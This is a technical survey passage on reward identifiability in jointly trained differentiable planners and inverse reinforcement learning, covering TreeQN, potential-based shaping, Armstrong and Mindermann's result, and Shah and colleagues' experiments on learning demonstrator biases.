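Farquhar and colleagues also examined the trained trees. Sometimes the values made sense, with good action sequences scoring above poor ones, but frequently the agent went on to take actions outside the highest-scoring branches. They report that they found no effective way to ground the components strongly without losing performance, which they say limits how far people can interpret the trees.

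So an observer can't use the top branch to forecast the agent's behaviour. The tree therefore fails as a readable plan, but the reward module isn't necessarily the cause, because several other things can cause the same mismatch.

One possible explanation for the mismatches is replanning. After each move, the agent builds a new tree from a new observation, and this tree looks one step further ahead than the old one. Oh and colleagues also saw mismatches in their network, even in a deterministic game with a directly trained reward output, and attributed them to replanning.

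The softmax backup is another possible cause. Suppose action A leads to a state whose four next actions are worth 1, 0, 0 and 0, and action B leads to a state whose next actions are all worth 0.6. Neither A nor B earns an immediate reward, and λ = 1. The best branch starts with A, so a planner that used the maximum would choose it. TreeQN's softmax-weighted average is about 0.48 for A's state and 0.6 for B's, so its agent chooses B. The agent's first move then differs from the best branch's, even though every number that went into the backup is correct. Training could correct the choice, but only by making some part of the tree inaccurate.

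The values and transitions may also be wrong. With η_s = 0, nothing requires a predicted latent state to resemble the encoding of any real situation. The reward module computes second-level rewards from these predicted states, so even if it is accurate on encoded observations, it could be inaccurate deeper in the tree.

State grounding brought no benefit, but moderate reward grounding improved the score. The pessimistic conclusion about interpreting trees therefore applies mainly to the predicted future states, and the reward output may be easier to interpret. It would have been fairly easy to check this by comparing predicted and received rewards at each level of the tree, including for actions the agent would not normally choose. Farquhar and colleagues report scores and describe the branches, but report no such comparison.

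### Later tests with less and more grounding

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) tested ATreeC with neither reward nor state grounding on Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. After a billion steps of training, ATreeC solved 57% of test levels. An ordinary convolutional network solved 92%, and a recurrent network with no built-in reward module or tree solved 99%. This is strong evidence that a tree-shaped network doesn't plan well merely because of its shape. It is weaker evidence about grounding, since Guez and colleagues didn't also run ATreeC with the reward term.

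The Differentiable Tree Search Network has more grounding than TreeQN. Mittal and Lee train it with a loss on its reward errors and another that keeps predicted latent states close to encoded ones, which resembles the state grounding that hadn't helped TreeQN. The choice of which branch to expand next depends on each branch's total predicted reward plus the value at its end, so the reward outputs affect which branches are searched as well as how they are scored.

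Mittal and Lee trained several agents on 1,000 expert routes out of a hall with two exits, then tested them in a hall with one. Their network reached the goal 99.3% of the time and TreeQN 51.8%, even though this TreeQN also had a reward loss. A search that used separately trained modules succeeded 86.9% of the time, which suggests that joint training was not enough for TreeQN to handle the new layout. But on their 16 video games, TreeQN did better on average than the separately trained modules. Because their network differs from TreeQN in both its search and its latent-state loss, we can't tell from this comparison which difference helped.

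Without its auxiliary losses, the new network's success rate in the one-exit hall fell from 99.3% to 91.1%. Mittal and Lee removed these losses together, so it is unknown how much of the drop came from removing reward grounding. But at least one jointly trained planner can evidently perform well with state grounding, or something close to it.

Their explanation of why joint training helps is also a reason to be careful with the reward output. The expert data contain no collisions, so a search may wrongly predict that the robot can go through a wall to the goal. When the modules are trained separately, nothing corrects this error, and longer searches lowered the success rate in the one-exit hall from 86.9% with 10 expansions to 80.4% with 50. In the jointly trained network, the mistaken route makes the final action values wrong, and the gradient lowers the estimates along that route until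 the search ignores it. This network's success rate rose slightly with longer searches, from 99.3% to 99.6%.

The gradient can do this by lowering a value, lowering a reward or changing a transition. The reward loss can't prevent it from lowering the reward, because the training data contain no collisions. This is much like the wall penalty in value iteration networks, except that here the penalty can appear in an agent trained with a reward loss, in the situations missing from its data. Mittal and Lee, like Farquhar and colleagues, measured the agents' performance but not the accuracy of their reward outputs.

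Recent designs still combine these components in different ways. *Valdi* (2026) trains its encoder jointly with the other parts and applies a direct reward loss to predicted latent states. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) adds decision-time tree search to standard Q-learning and keeps the tree shallow so that errors in the predicted states don't accumulate.

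## Why can different rewards, values and transitions give the same behaviour?

An agent can behave perfectly while its reward module is wrong, because many combinations of rewards, values and transitions lead to the same actions. A reward is identifiable if the data determine it up to a stated set of harmless changes. Most identifiability theorems assume the observer knows the policy exactly, so collecting more of the same behaviour doesn't remove the ambiguity they describe.

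### Scaling the reward and adding a constant

Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number multiplies all the action values by that number, so the best action stays the same. The behaviour of an agent that always takes the best action therefore doesn't depend on the scale of its rewards, but the behaviour of an agent that chooses through a softmax does. In the three-cell corridor, a softmax agent moves right from cell 1 about 52% of the time, and would do so about 71% of the time if the rewards were ten times as large. But if there is a trainable weight between the action values and the softmax, as in the final layer of a value iteration network, training can adjust that weight to cancel a change of scale.

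If a task never ends, adding a constant k to every reward raises every value by k/(1 − γ) and changes no decisions. The corridor task does end, so adding a constant can change the best policy. With k = 0.2, entering cell 3 earns 1.2 once, while pushing against the wall forever earns 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so the best policy is to avoid the goal. The same is true for any k above 1/9.

### Potential-based shaping

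A less obvious change adds a different amount to each move:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state, except that it must be 0 in states where the episode has ended. Over two steps from s₀, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)], so the terms containing Φ(s₁) cancel. Over a whole episode, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it starts, so every plan's return changes by the same amount. Each action value becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which preserves the ranking of actions and their softmax probabilities.

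Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that this change, called potential-based shaping, preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except positive scaling can make the resulting policy suboptimal. Adding a constant is the special case where Φ is the same everywhere, which is why it fails to preserve the optimal policy in tasks that end.

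Shaping can hide the goal completely. In the corridor, let Φ be the optimal value function, so Φ(1) = 0.9, Φ(2) = 1 and Φ(3) = 0.

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Left from cell 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 |
| Right from cell 2 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Left from cell 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 |

Reaching the goal no longer earns a positive reward, but moving left now carries a penalty, so the agent still moves right in both cells by the same margins as before. Someone reading this table would conclude that the agent moves right to avoid the penalty.

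Each shaped reward here is the action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much worse the action is than the best one. Learning algorithms can produce such rewards without anyone intending it. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) shows that a simple version of its inverse reinforcement learning method converges to the expert's advantage.

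If the environment stays fixed and the planner always takes the best action, even more reward tables produce the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policy in one environment. In the corridor, these changes can produce any table that gives 0 for moving right and a negative number for moving left. The two penalties could be −5 and −0.001.

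### Every value function fits some reward

A softmax policy carries more information than a list of best actions, and we can say exactly how much ambiguity remains. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, with weight λ. Such a soft-optimal agent takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/λ), where V includes the expected future bonuses.

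Suppose we know this policy, the transition probabilities, γ and λ. Cao and colleagues' theorem says that for any function v we choose, exactly one reward makes the policy soft-optimal and has v as its value function:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The formula comes from rearranging the equation for π. The harder part of the proof is showing that an agent with this reward has the values v. This step uses γ being below 1 to rule out any difference between the agent's values and v.

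Different rewards can give the same policy because there are more rewards than independent action probabilities. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n degrees of freedom in the rewards. The corridor has four rewards and two independent probabilities, so two degrees of freedom remain.

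For example, suppose an expert moves right 90% of the time in both cells and λ = 1. Three choices of v give these rewards:

| Move | v(1) = 0, v(2) = 0 | v(1) = 1.10, v(2) = 1.11 | v(1) = 0, v(2) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 1 | −0.11 | 0 | −9.1 |
| Left from cell 1 | −2.30 | −2.19 | −2.3 |
| Right from cell 2 | −0.11 | 1 | 9.9 |
| Left from cell 2 | −2.30 | −2.19 | 7.7 |

All three columns produce the same behaviour. With v = 0, the rewards are the logarithms of the expert's probabilities, so the reward module is a copy of the policy. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly set v = 0, which amounts to assuming that the expert doesn't look ahead. The rewards in the middle column look like those of a task with a goal. In the last column, moving away from the goal has a reward of 7.7, and moving towards it from cell 1 has a reward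 of −9.1.

Economists had found the same ambiguity earlier, in models that infer people's preferences from sequences of choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that these models and soft-optimal agents are mathematically equivalent and traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. In both settings, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by shaping. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that the policy depends only on differences between the actions' totals, so adding the same amount to every total in a state doesn't change the policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where rewards can also vary freely in situations the policy has zero probability of reaching.

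### What happens when the controls change

Suppose someone swaps the controls in cell 1, so that pressing right pushes the agent against the wall and pressing left moves it to cell 2. The agent gets a correct new transition model but keeps its table of rewards for each cell and button.

With the true table, the agent adapts. Pressing left in cell 1 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and pressing right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it presses left and then reaches the goal. With the shaped table, pressing right in cell 1 still earns 0, while pressing left earns −0.09 and leads to a cell from which the agent can earn nothing positive. So it presses right forever and never reaches the goal.

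The stored numbers were correct shaping terms only for the old controls. Fu and colleagues make the general point that if shaping depends on where each action leads, a table indexed by state and action stops being valid shaping once the actions lead elsewhere. A module that took the next cell as input instead of the button would give 0 for going from cell 1 to cell 2 and −0.09 for staying in cell 1, whichever button the agent pressed, so the agent would reach the goal.

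A module that takes all three inputs (the cell, the button and the next cell) has another problem. Before the swap, pressing left in cell 1 never led to cell 2, so no behaviour could constrain the module's output for that combination. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the dynamics differ between training and use, a reward that fits the training behaviour perfectly can have any expected value. They note that the result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state.

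### Moving value into the reward

When an agent has a separate value module and its training constrains only the total of reward and value, as TreeQN's main loss does, different rewards and values can also give the same total. In a tree of depth 1, that total is r(s, a) + γV(s′). Adding γg(s′) to the reward and subtracting g(s′) from the value leaves it unchanged for any function g of the next state.

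In the corridor, all of the value can be moved into the reward. The reward module then outputs the full action values (0.9 and 0.81 in cell 1; 1 and 0.81 in cell 2), and the value module outputs 0. The reward module could instead output 0 everywhere if the value module output 1.11 for cell 3, even though the episode ends there.

A similar equivalence holds during learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that receives the original rewards but starts with action values raised by the potential.

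A deeper tree with shared weights rules out this simple exchange. If the module that outputs full action values is used in a tree of depth 2, with a maximum as the backup, the tree counts future reward twice. In cell 2, moving right scores 1, but moving left scores 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62, so the agent moves away from the goal.

However, training at depth 2 doesn't force the rewards to be correct. Suppose the value module outputs 0 everywhere, and the reward module outputs 0.426 for entering cell 1, 0 for entering cell 2 and 1 for entering cell 3. A tree of depth 2 then gives the correct action value for every move. For example, moving left from cell 2 scores 0.426 + 0.9 × 0.426 = 0.81. The reward module can therefore still learn errors that cancel out errors in the value module.

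If the transition model is correct, requiring the same modules to give correct action values at depths 1 and 2 would remove this freedom. Correct values at depth 1 mean that the totals on the second level of the tree are the true action values, so their maximum is the true V(s′). For the values at depth 2 to be correct as well, the reward must then be Q(s, a) − γV(s′), which is the true reward. This works only if the loss compares action values with correct targets. If the loss compares only choices, shaping is still possible at every depth.

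It also works only if weight sharing has its intended effect. Farquhar and colleagues warn that TreeQN could use different parts of its latent space at different levels of the tree. The same weights could then act as one reward function at the first level and another at the second, and predicted reward could move between the levels without changing the total. They scale each latent state to length 1 partly to discourage this.

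### Compensating for a wrong transition model

Cao and colleagues' theorem assumes known transition probabilities, but a jointly trained planner usually learns its own. If its transition model P̂ is wrong, the planner can still compute the correct action values, provided the reward module outputs

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ [P(s′|s, a) − P̂(s′|s, a)] V(s′)

The second term adds the future value that the wrong model leaves out, or subtracts the value that it wrongly includes. Such a reward exists for every P̂. Together, the reward and P̂ are value equivalent for V, meaning that they give it the correct Bellman update despite being wrong in other respects.

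For example, suppose the corridor agent's model wrongly predicts that moving left from cell 1 leads to cell 2. The reward module can compensate by outputting 0.9 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.09 for that move. The shaped table has the same number for that move, although its transition model was correct, so we can't tell from the number alone whether it comes from shaping or compensates for a wrong transition.

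Correcting only one of the two parts can make the agent worse. If we reset this reward to its true value of 0 but don't change the transition model, moving left from cell 1 scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the same as moving right. The agent then no longer prefers approaching the goal to pushing against the wall. The wall penalty in value iteration networks also compensates for errors in the transition model, but more loosely.

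### Planners that minimise, and planners nobody knows

So far we have assumed that the planner maximises total reward. A planner that minimises the total and receives −r instead of r takes the same actions, but its reward module outputs penalties at the agent's goals. The learned kernels of a value iteration network allow this sign change. TreeQN excludes it because it adds the reward output directly to the action value and favours high values.

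Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be inferred about an agent's reward if its planner is completely unknown. They focus on people, whose choices reflect biases as well as preferences. They define a planner as any function that turns a reward into a policy. Every reward is then compatible with every policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always output that policy. In a neural agent, such a planner corresponds to a bypass path that has learned the whole task.

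The natural reply is that such planners are contrived, and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward together. Three useless explanations come close to the minimum:

- a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs the observed policy, with a reward of 0 everywhere
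- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

If a planner and a reward sensibly explain an agent's behaviour, the reversed planner with the negated reward explains the same behaviour and is about equally simple. Observing the agent in more environments may not show which pair is correct, because an unknown planner could behave differently in each one.

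Program length depends on the programming language, so the theorems hold only for languages in which operations like negating a reward are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the useless ones, and support this by pointing to the complexity of human biases. Gradient descent also doesn't search for the shortest program, so the result doesn't predict what a neural network will learn.

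They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about the planner or the reward that don't come from behaviour. The designer of a differentiable planner adds such an assumption by specifying the planning procedure. If the procedure is fixed and nothing bypasses it, this rules out most of the useless explanations. The assumption becomes weaker the more of the procedure training can change. Even with a fixed planner, one of the useless explanations can remain in a different form. In the corridor, for example, a module that outputs 1 for pressing right and 0 for pressing left produces the correct behaviour in a tree of depth 1 whose values are 0.

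### Harmless for which purpose?

Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity matters only if the rewards that fit the data lead to different results in the intended use. Any reward with the right optimal policy is enough to find a good policy for the environment that produced the data. Interpreting the reward module or reusing it in another environment requires determining the reward more precisely.

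| Change | Acting in the same environment | Reading the module | Reusing it with new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Harmless for a planner that takes the best action; changes a softmax unless its temperature changes too | Harmless if people only compare rewards with each other | As for acting |
| Adding a constant | Harmless if episodes never end | Can make penalties look like rewards | Harmless if episodes still never end |
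| Shaping | Harmless | Can hide the goal | Safe if the module computes it from the state and next state; unsafe in a stored table of states and actions |
| Moving value into reward | Harmless at the depth used in training | Mixes immediate and future reward | Unsafe |
| Compensating for wrong transitions | Harmless while both parts stay the same | Mixes facts about movement into the reward | Unsafe |
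| Negating the reward and the planner | Harmless | Swaps good and bad | Harmful if a normal planner uses the module |

The scale of the rewards also matters for editing. A designer who adds a penalty of 1 for a new hazard needs to know whether the module assigns the goal a reward of 1 or 100.

### What makes the reward identifiable

To recover the reward, an observer needs data or assumptions that separate immediate reward from future value. For example, the observer could watch agents that have the same reward but discount the future differently. In the corridor, a softmax agent with the true rewards and one with the shaped table behave identically at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5, the agent with the true rewards moves right 56% of the time in cell 1 and 68% in cell 2, while the agent with the shaped table does so 52% and 55% of the time. An agent that always takes its best action would move right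 in every case, so its choices would not show which rewards it has.

Cao and colleagues prove that two soft-optimal experts with the same reward are enough to identify it up to a constant, if their discounts or dynamics differ in a suitable way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a test. They combine the experts' transition matrices and discounts into one matrix, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The rank is very sensitive to small errors, so they give a separate condition for transition probabilities estimated from data.

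Some rewards can't be recovered from behaviour, no matter how many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, which changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. Suppose an agent gets an extra reward on every sunny day. It can't influence the number of sunny days, so the extra reward never affects its choices.

A deadline can also help identify the reward, because an agent's choices near the end depend less on the future. On the last step they depend only on the immediate reward and the value of the final state. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward doesn't change over time and the value of each final state is known, a single expert's changing behaviour can identify the reward up to a constant. The agent must also be able to reach every state, and its actions must have sufficiently varied effects.

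Another approach restricts what the reward can depend on. Fu and colleagues show that if the true and learned rewards both depend only on the current state, the learned reward can be correct up to a constant and keep working when the dynamics change. They also show that only state-based rewards have this guarantee for all dynamics. The environment must meet a condition, which Cao and colleagues corrected because they found its original statement imprecise. Two states are linked if different actions from some third state can lead to one or the other. If transitions are deterministic, the reward is identifiable exactly when chains of links connect all the states. If transitions are random, the actions must also have varied enough effects.

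In the corridor, making the reward depend only on the cell the agent enters leaves only one free number, c, in the possible shaping terms. Entering cell 1 or 2 gives −0.1c, and entering cell 3 gives 1 − c. With c = 1, the agent gets −0.1 for every step that doesn't reach the goal and 0 for reaching it. This differs from the true reward, but entering cell 3 still gives the highest reward, and this reward still leads the agent there after the controls in cell 1 are swapped.

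Fu and colleagues build the restriction into their method by learning a score of the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where h represents the shaping separately from the reward g. Kang lists four requirements for g to be the true reward: the reward must depend only on the state, the dynamics must be deterministic, the states must be sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training must converge exactly. If any of these fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

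Economists usually fix the reward for one action in every state in advance, which determines all the other rewards. In Kang's example, a model of when to replace a bus engine, the cost of a new engine is known. But if an analyst sets the fixed rewards to 0 for convenience, the result is one of many reward functions that fit the behaviour, and may not be the true one.

The reward doesn't always need to be fully identified. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any reward that fits two experts leads to an optimal policy in a third environment. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related result in which linearly independent transition matrices across environments guarantee transfer.

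These theorems assume that the observer knows the correct dynamics in each environment, but the shared movement kernels of a value iteration network can't represent them. When Tamar and colleagues trained such a network on many maps, the data may have contained enough information to identify the reward, but the network couldn't use it.

### When the expert doesn't fit the planner

The conditions also assume that the planner's model of the expert is correct. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents that divide a reward t steps away by 1 + t instead of multiplying it by γᵗ. This is closer to how people behave. In the paper's example, joining a gym costs 1, exercising costs 16 and the later benefit is worth 30. Before joining, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it joins.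 After joining, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it goes home without exercising.

An ordinary planner, which discounts by γᵗ, could reproduce this behaviour only with a different reward, such as one that makes joining a gym pleasant in itself. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of agents like this generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to determine the correct optimal policy, which matters for planners trained to imitate people.

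When several rewards fit the data, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss across those rewards. Suppose the controls in cell 1 have been swapped, and an observer knows only that either the true table or the shaped table is correct. Pressing right forever loses 0.9 if the true table is correct. Pressing left and then going to the goal loses 0.09 if the shaped table is correct, so it is the safer choice. The size of the worst-case loss also shows whether the data are good enough for the intended use, whereas Skalse and colleagues' criterion gives only a yes or no.

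## Can the true reward be recovered from a jointly trained planner?

Behaviour alone doesn't determine an agent's reward, but we can't infer from this which of the possible rewards gradient descent will find. In a few experiments, researchers learned a reward together with a planner or a transition model, then compared it with a true reward they knew. The learned reward came close to the true one only when they had also constrained the other parts, for example by training the planner on known rewards first.

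### Learning a demonstrator's way of planning

The clearest test comes from Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), who tried in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* to infer what people want from what they do, even though people plan badly in systematic ways. For example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A program that assumes the student plans well might infer that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines. Researchers could build in a particular bias, but if they choose the wrong one, the program will still infer the wrong reward. So Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planning method from data.

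A value iteration network served as the model of the demonstrator's planning. It takes in a map of the walls and a table with one reward per cell, and outputs action probabilities for every cell. Gradient descent can adjust the network's weights, which represent how the demonstrator plans, or the reward tables, which represent what the demonstrator wants, or both. Each map has its own table, so unlike Tamar and colleagues' networks, this one has no shared module that computes rewards from an image. The network's first layers turn the table into an internal "proxy reward", and the network runs value iteration on that instead of on the table itself.

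The maps were random 14×14 grids in which seven cells had non-zero rewards and moves sometimes slipped sideways. Shah and colleagues simulated the demonstrators, so they knew the true rewards. One demonstrator planned optimally, and five were biased:

- A naive procrastinator discounted the future hyperbolically and gave in to small rewards on the way to a large one.
- A sophisticated procrastinator had the same discounting but foresaw the temptation and took a longer route around it.
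- A myopic planner looked only a few steps ahead.
- An overconfident planner overestimated the chance of each move's most likely outcome.
- An underconfident planner underestimated it.

Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose actions through a softmax, for twelve demonstrators in all. The learner received 8,000 policies from each.

Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward table by planning optimally with it and measuring how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. This tests whether the table is useful to a planner other than the one trained with it.

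### Known rewards, or a sensible starting point

Algorithm 1 assumes that the true rewards are known for some tasks. It trains the network on 7,000 policies with their true reward tables, then freezes the network and fits reward tables to the remaining 1,000 policies.

Algorithm 2 has no known rewards for the demonstrator. It assumes instead that the demonstrator is close to optimal, and it has three stages:

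1. It simulates 7,000 policies of an optimal agent on random maps and trains the network to imitate them.
2. It freezes the network and fits a reward table to each of the demonstrator's 8,000 policies.
3. It trains the network and all the tables jointly.

Shah and colleagues also tried Algorithm 2 without its first two stages, so joint training started with an untrained network. In another variant, they alternated between training the network and training the tables. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator. The last column shows how often the learned network and table together predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same.

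| Method | True reward earned | Actions predicted on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Algorithm 2 (joint, with initialisation) | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Alternating, with initialisation | 86.2% | 62.8% |
| Joint, without initialisation | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Alternating, without initialisation | −4.2% | 63.0% |
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Joint training without initialisation predicted actions better than any other method, and its reward tables were almost worthless to an optimal planner.

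### Why good predictions didn't mean a good reward

The accuracy test uses the table and the network together, so it can't detect an error in the table that the network undoes. Suppose the table marks the cell to the left of the goal, and the network's first layers shift every mark one cell to the right. The network then plans with the correct reward and will still predict the right actions when the walls change. But an optimal planner given the table itself will go to the wrong cell and may earn nothing.

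Testing on new maps shows here that the network and table work together in more than one maze. Such testing is normally a good way to detect memorisation, but it doesn't establish that the table would function the same way with any other planner.

Joint training without initialisation has the same reward score, 2.6% with an uncertainty of 3.7, for all twelve demonstrators. Different behaviour shouldn't give identical scores, so the published column may contain a mistake, or the tables may have stayed close to their starting values. The alternating variants don't have this problem, and they lead to the same conclusion. They predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions almost equally well with and without initialisation (62.8% and 63.0%), but their reward scores were 86.2% with it and −4.2% without it.

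Joint training helped with a noisy demonstrator when the network had already learned to plan optimally. With that network frozen, the inferred rewards earned 87.3% for the optimal demonstrator but only 8.5% for its noisy version. Joint training raised the second figure to 91.3%, probably because the table already has roughly its intended meaning after the first two stages, and a small change to the network is enough to account for the noise. However, the loss doesn't enforce that meaning, and a demonstrator far from optimal might require larger changes.

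### What the approximate planner costs

Shah and colleagues also replaced the network with exact value iteration, which they softened so that gradients could pass through it. For the optimal demonstrator, the inferred reward then earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the two algorithms. (The paper's main text gives 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but the full results list that score for the alternating version.) They conclude that learning the planner helps somewhat, but that a neural planner's inaccuracy outweighs this benefit.

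That conclusion holds only for the six demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner beat both algorithms every time. For the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner's reward earned 8.7%, while both algorithms earned more than 91%. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, Algorithm 1 earned 89.5%, Algorithm 2 earned 86.4% and the exact planner 71.9%. An exact planner that also modelled the noise might have done better, but the paper doesn't report one. So an exact planner recovers the reward very well if its assumptions about the demonstrator are right, but can fail badly if they are wrong.

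The exact planner had the best reward in this experiment but was the worst at prediction. It predicted only 25.7% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, while random guessing among the five available actions would get 20%. Shah and colleagues note that high accuracy is difficult because many cells have several equally good actions. The networks may have predicted better because they learned which of these the demonstrator tends to pick, which an exact planner can't do, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

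Even the high scores don't show that the tables matched the true rewards. Shah and colleagues point out that an agent can do nearly as well as possible in these grids by finding the best cell and staying there. A table could therefore score well if it marked this cell correctly but got the other six rewards wrong.

The demonstrators were also simulated, the grids were small, and the learner saw each demonstrator's complete policy on each map. Both algorithms assume that a demonstrator has the same bias on every map, but real people probably have different biases in different tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) later used the original code to rerun Algorithm 1 and the planners with fixed assumptions over 30 trials, as baselines for a newer method. It did not include Algorithm 2.

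### Learning the reward and the transitions together

In other experiments, the planning procedure is fixed and the transition model is what training can change. Errors in the reward and the transition model can then cancel out, as in the corridor. To limit this, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a second term to the objective:

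log π(a|s) + λ log P̂(s′|s, a)

The first term is higher when the planner, using the learned reward and the learned model P̂, assigns a high probability to the expert's action. The second term, weighted by λ, is higher when P̂ predicts the observed next state well.

The method was tested on a 5×5 grid where an expert walked from the lower left corner to the upper right. Each learned reward function was converted into shares that sum to 1, so the true reward has a share of 1 in the goal corner and 0 elsewhere.

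| Training | Share of reward in the goal corner | Where most of the rest went |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | Spread out, including 0.23 on two cells far from the goal |
| Joint, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | Cells next to the goal |
| Joint, λ = 10 | 0.41 | Cells next to the goal |
| Transition model first, then reward | 0.36 | Spread over many cells |

All four agents gave the goal corner the highest reward. With λ = 0.001, the agent also predicted illegal diagonal moves, which tended to point towards the goal. A higher λ made these moves rarer. The staged agent predicted illegal moves too, but in random directions. On this one small grid, joint training with enough weight on accurate transitions gave a better reward than learning the transitions first. But even the better rewards were spread over the cells near the goal, as a value function would be.

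An earlier method, presented in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016), included the same kind of pressure. It was tested on a simulated agent crossing open ground, where moves succeeded 80% of the time, and forest, where they succeeded 30% of the time. The reward had only two adjustable weights, one for the brightness of the satellite image and one for the goal. Joint training produced more accurate transition probabilities than estimating them from the observed moves alone, because the agent's choice of route also gives evidence of where moves tend to fail. The learned reward and transitions also predicted behaviour better on a second map. But predicting behaviour tests the reward only indirectly, and Shah and colleagues' results show how misleading such a test can be.

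People may also act on false beliefs about what their actions do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) first learns the transition model that a user seems to believe in, then holds that model fixed while inferring the reward. It recovered accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations, while a standard method that assumed the user knew the real dynamics did not.

Recovery is easier when the model has few unknowns and the right form. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) trains a controller that plans a short sequence of actions to minimise a cost, or negative reward. For a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, the unknowns were a few physical quantities, such as mass and length, plus a goal state and the weights on the distance from it. Training on the expert's actions alone recovered the true cost and dynamics "in many cases". Learning the goal and the weights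 together was unstable, so training alternated between them every 10 passes through the data. *Differentiable Implicit Layers* (2020) also reports recovering the true dynamics and cost from observed actions, in a linear problem.

Learning can fail even when the model has the right form. In a simpler test, *Differentiable MPC* gave the learner the true cost, leaving only the linear dynamics to learn. Four of eight runs recovered them, but the other four got stuck, and their dynamics moved far from the true ones. The stuck runs also imitated the expert imperfectly, so these failures were visible, whereas the predictions in Shah and colleagues' experiment would not have revealed the problem.

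If the learner can choose the expert's environment, it can also collect demonstrations under different dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects the dynamics for each round, because demonstrations under any one choice reveal only some components of the reward.

### A robot that learns its own reward

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold et al., 2026) describes MPAIL2, which learns a task on a real robot arm from 10 to 15 demonstrations. The demonstrations consist of camera images and usually the arm's own sensor readings, with no rewards or record of the actions. MPAIL2 learned to pick up and place a block in under 40 minutes, and its best checkpoints succeeded 82% of the time.

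Its reward module scores a move from one latent state, z, to the next, z′. Training maximises:

average r(z, z′) in the demonstrations − average r(z, z′) in the robot's own experience − a penalty that keeps the slope of r close to 1

The output therefore measures how much a movement resembles the demonstrations rather than the robot's past behaviour. It changes as the robot improves, and training never compares it with a task reward. The planner samples sequences of seven actions, adds up the predicted rewards and a final value for each, and favours the highest totals. Because this procedure is fixed and the loss requires higher rewards for demonstrations, training can't produce a reversed reward paired with a planner that minimises it.

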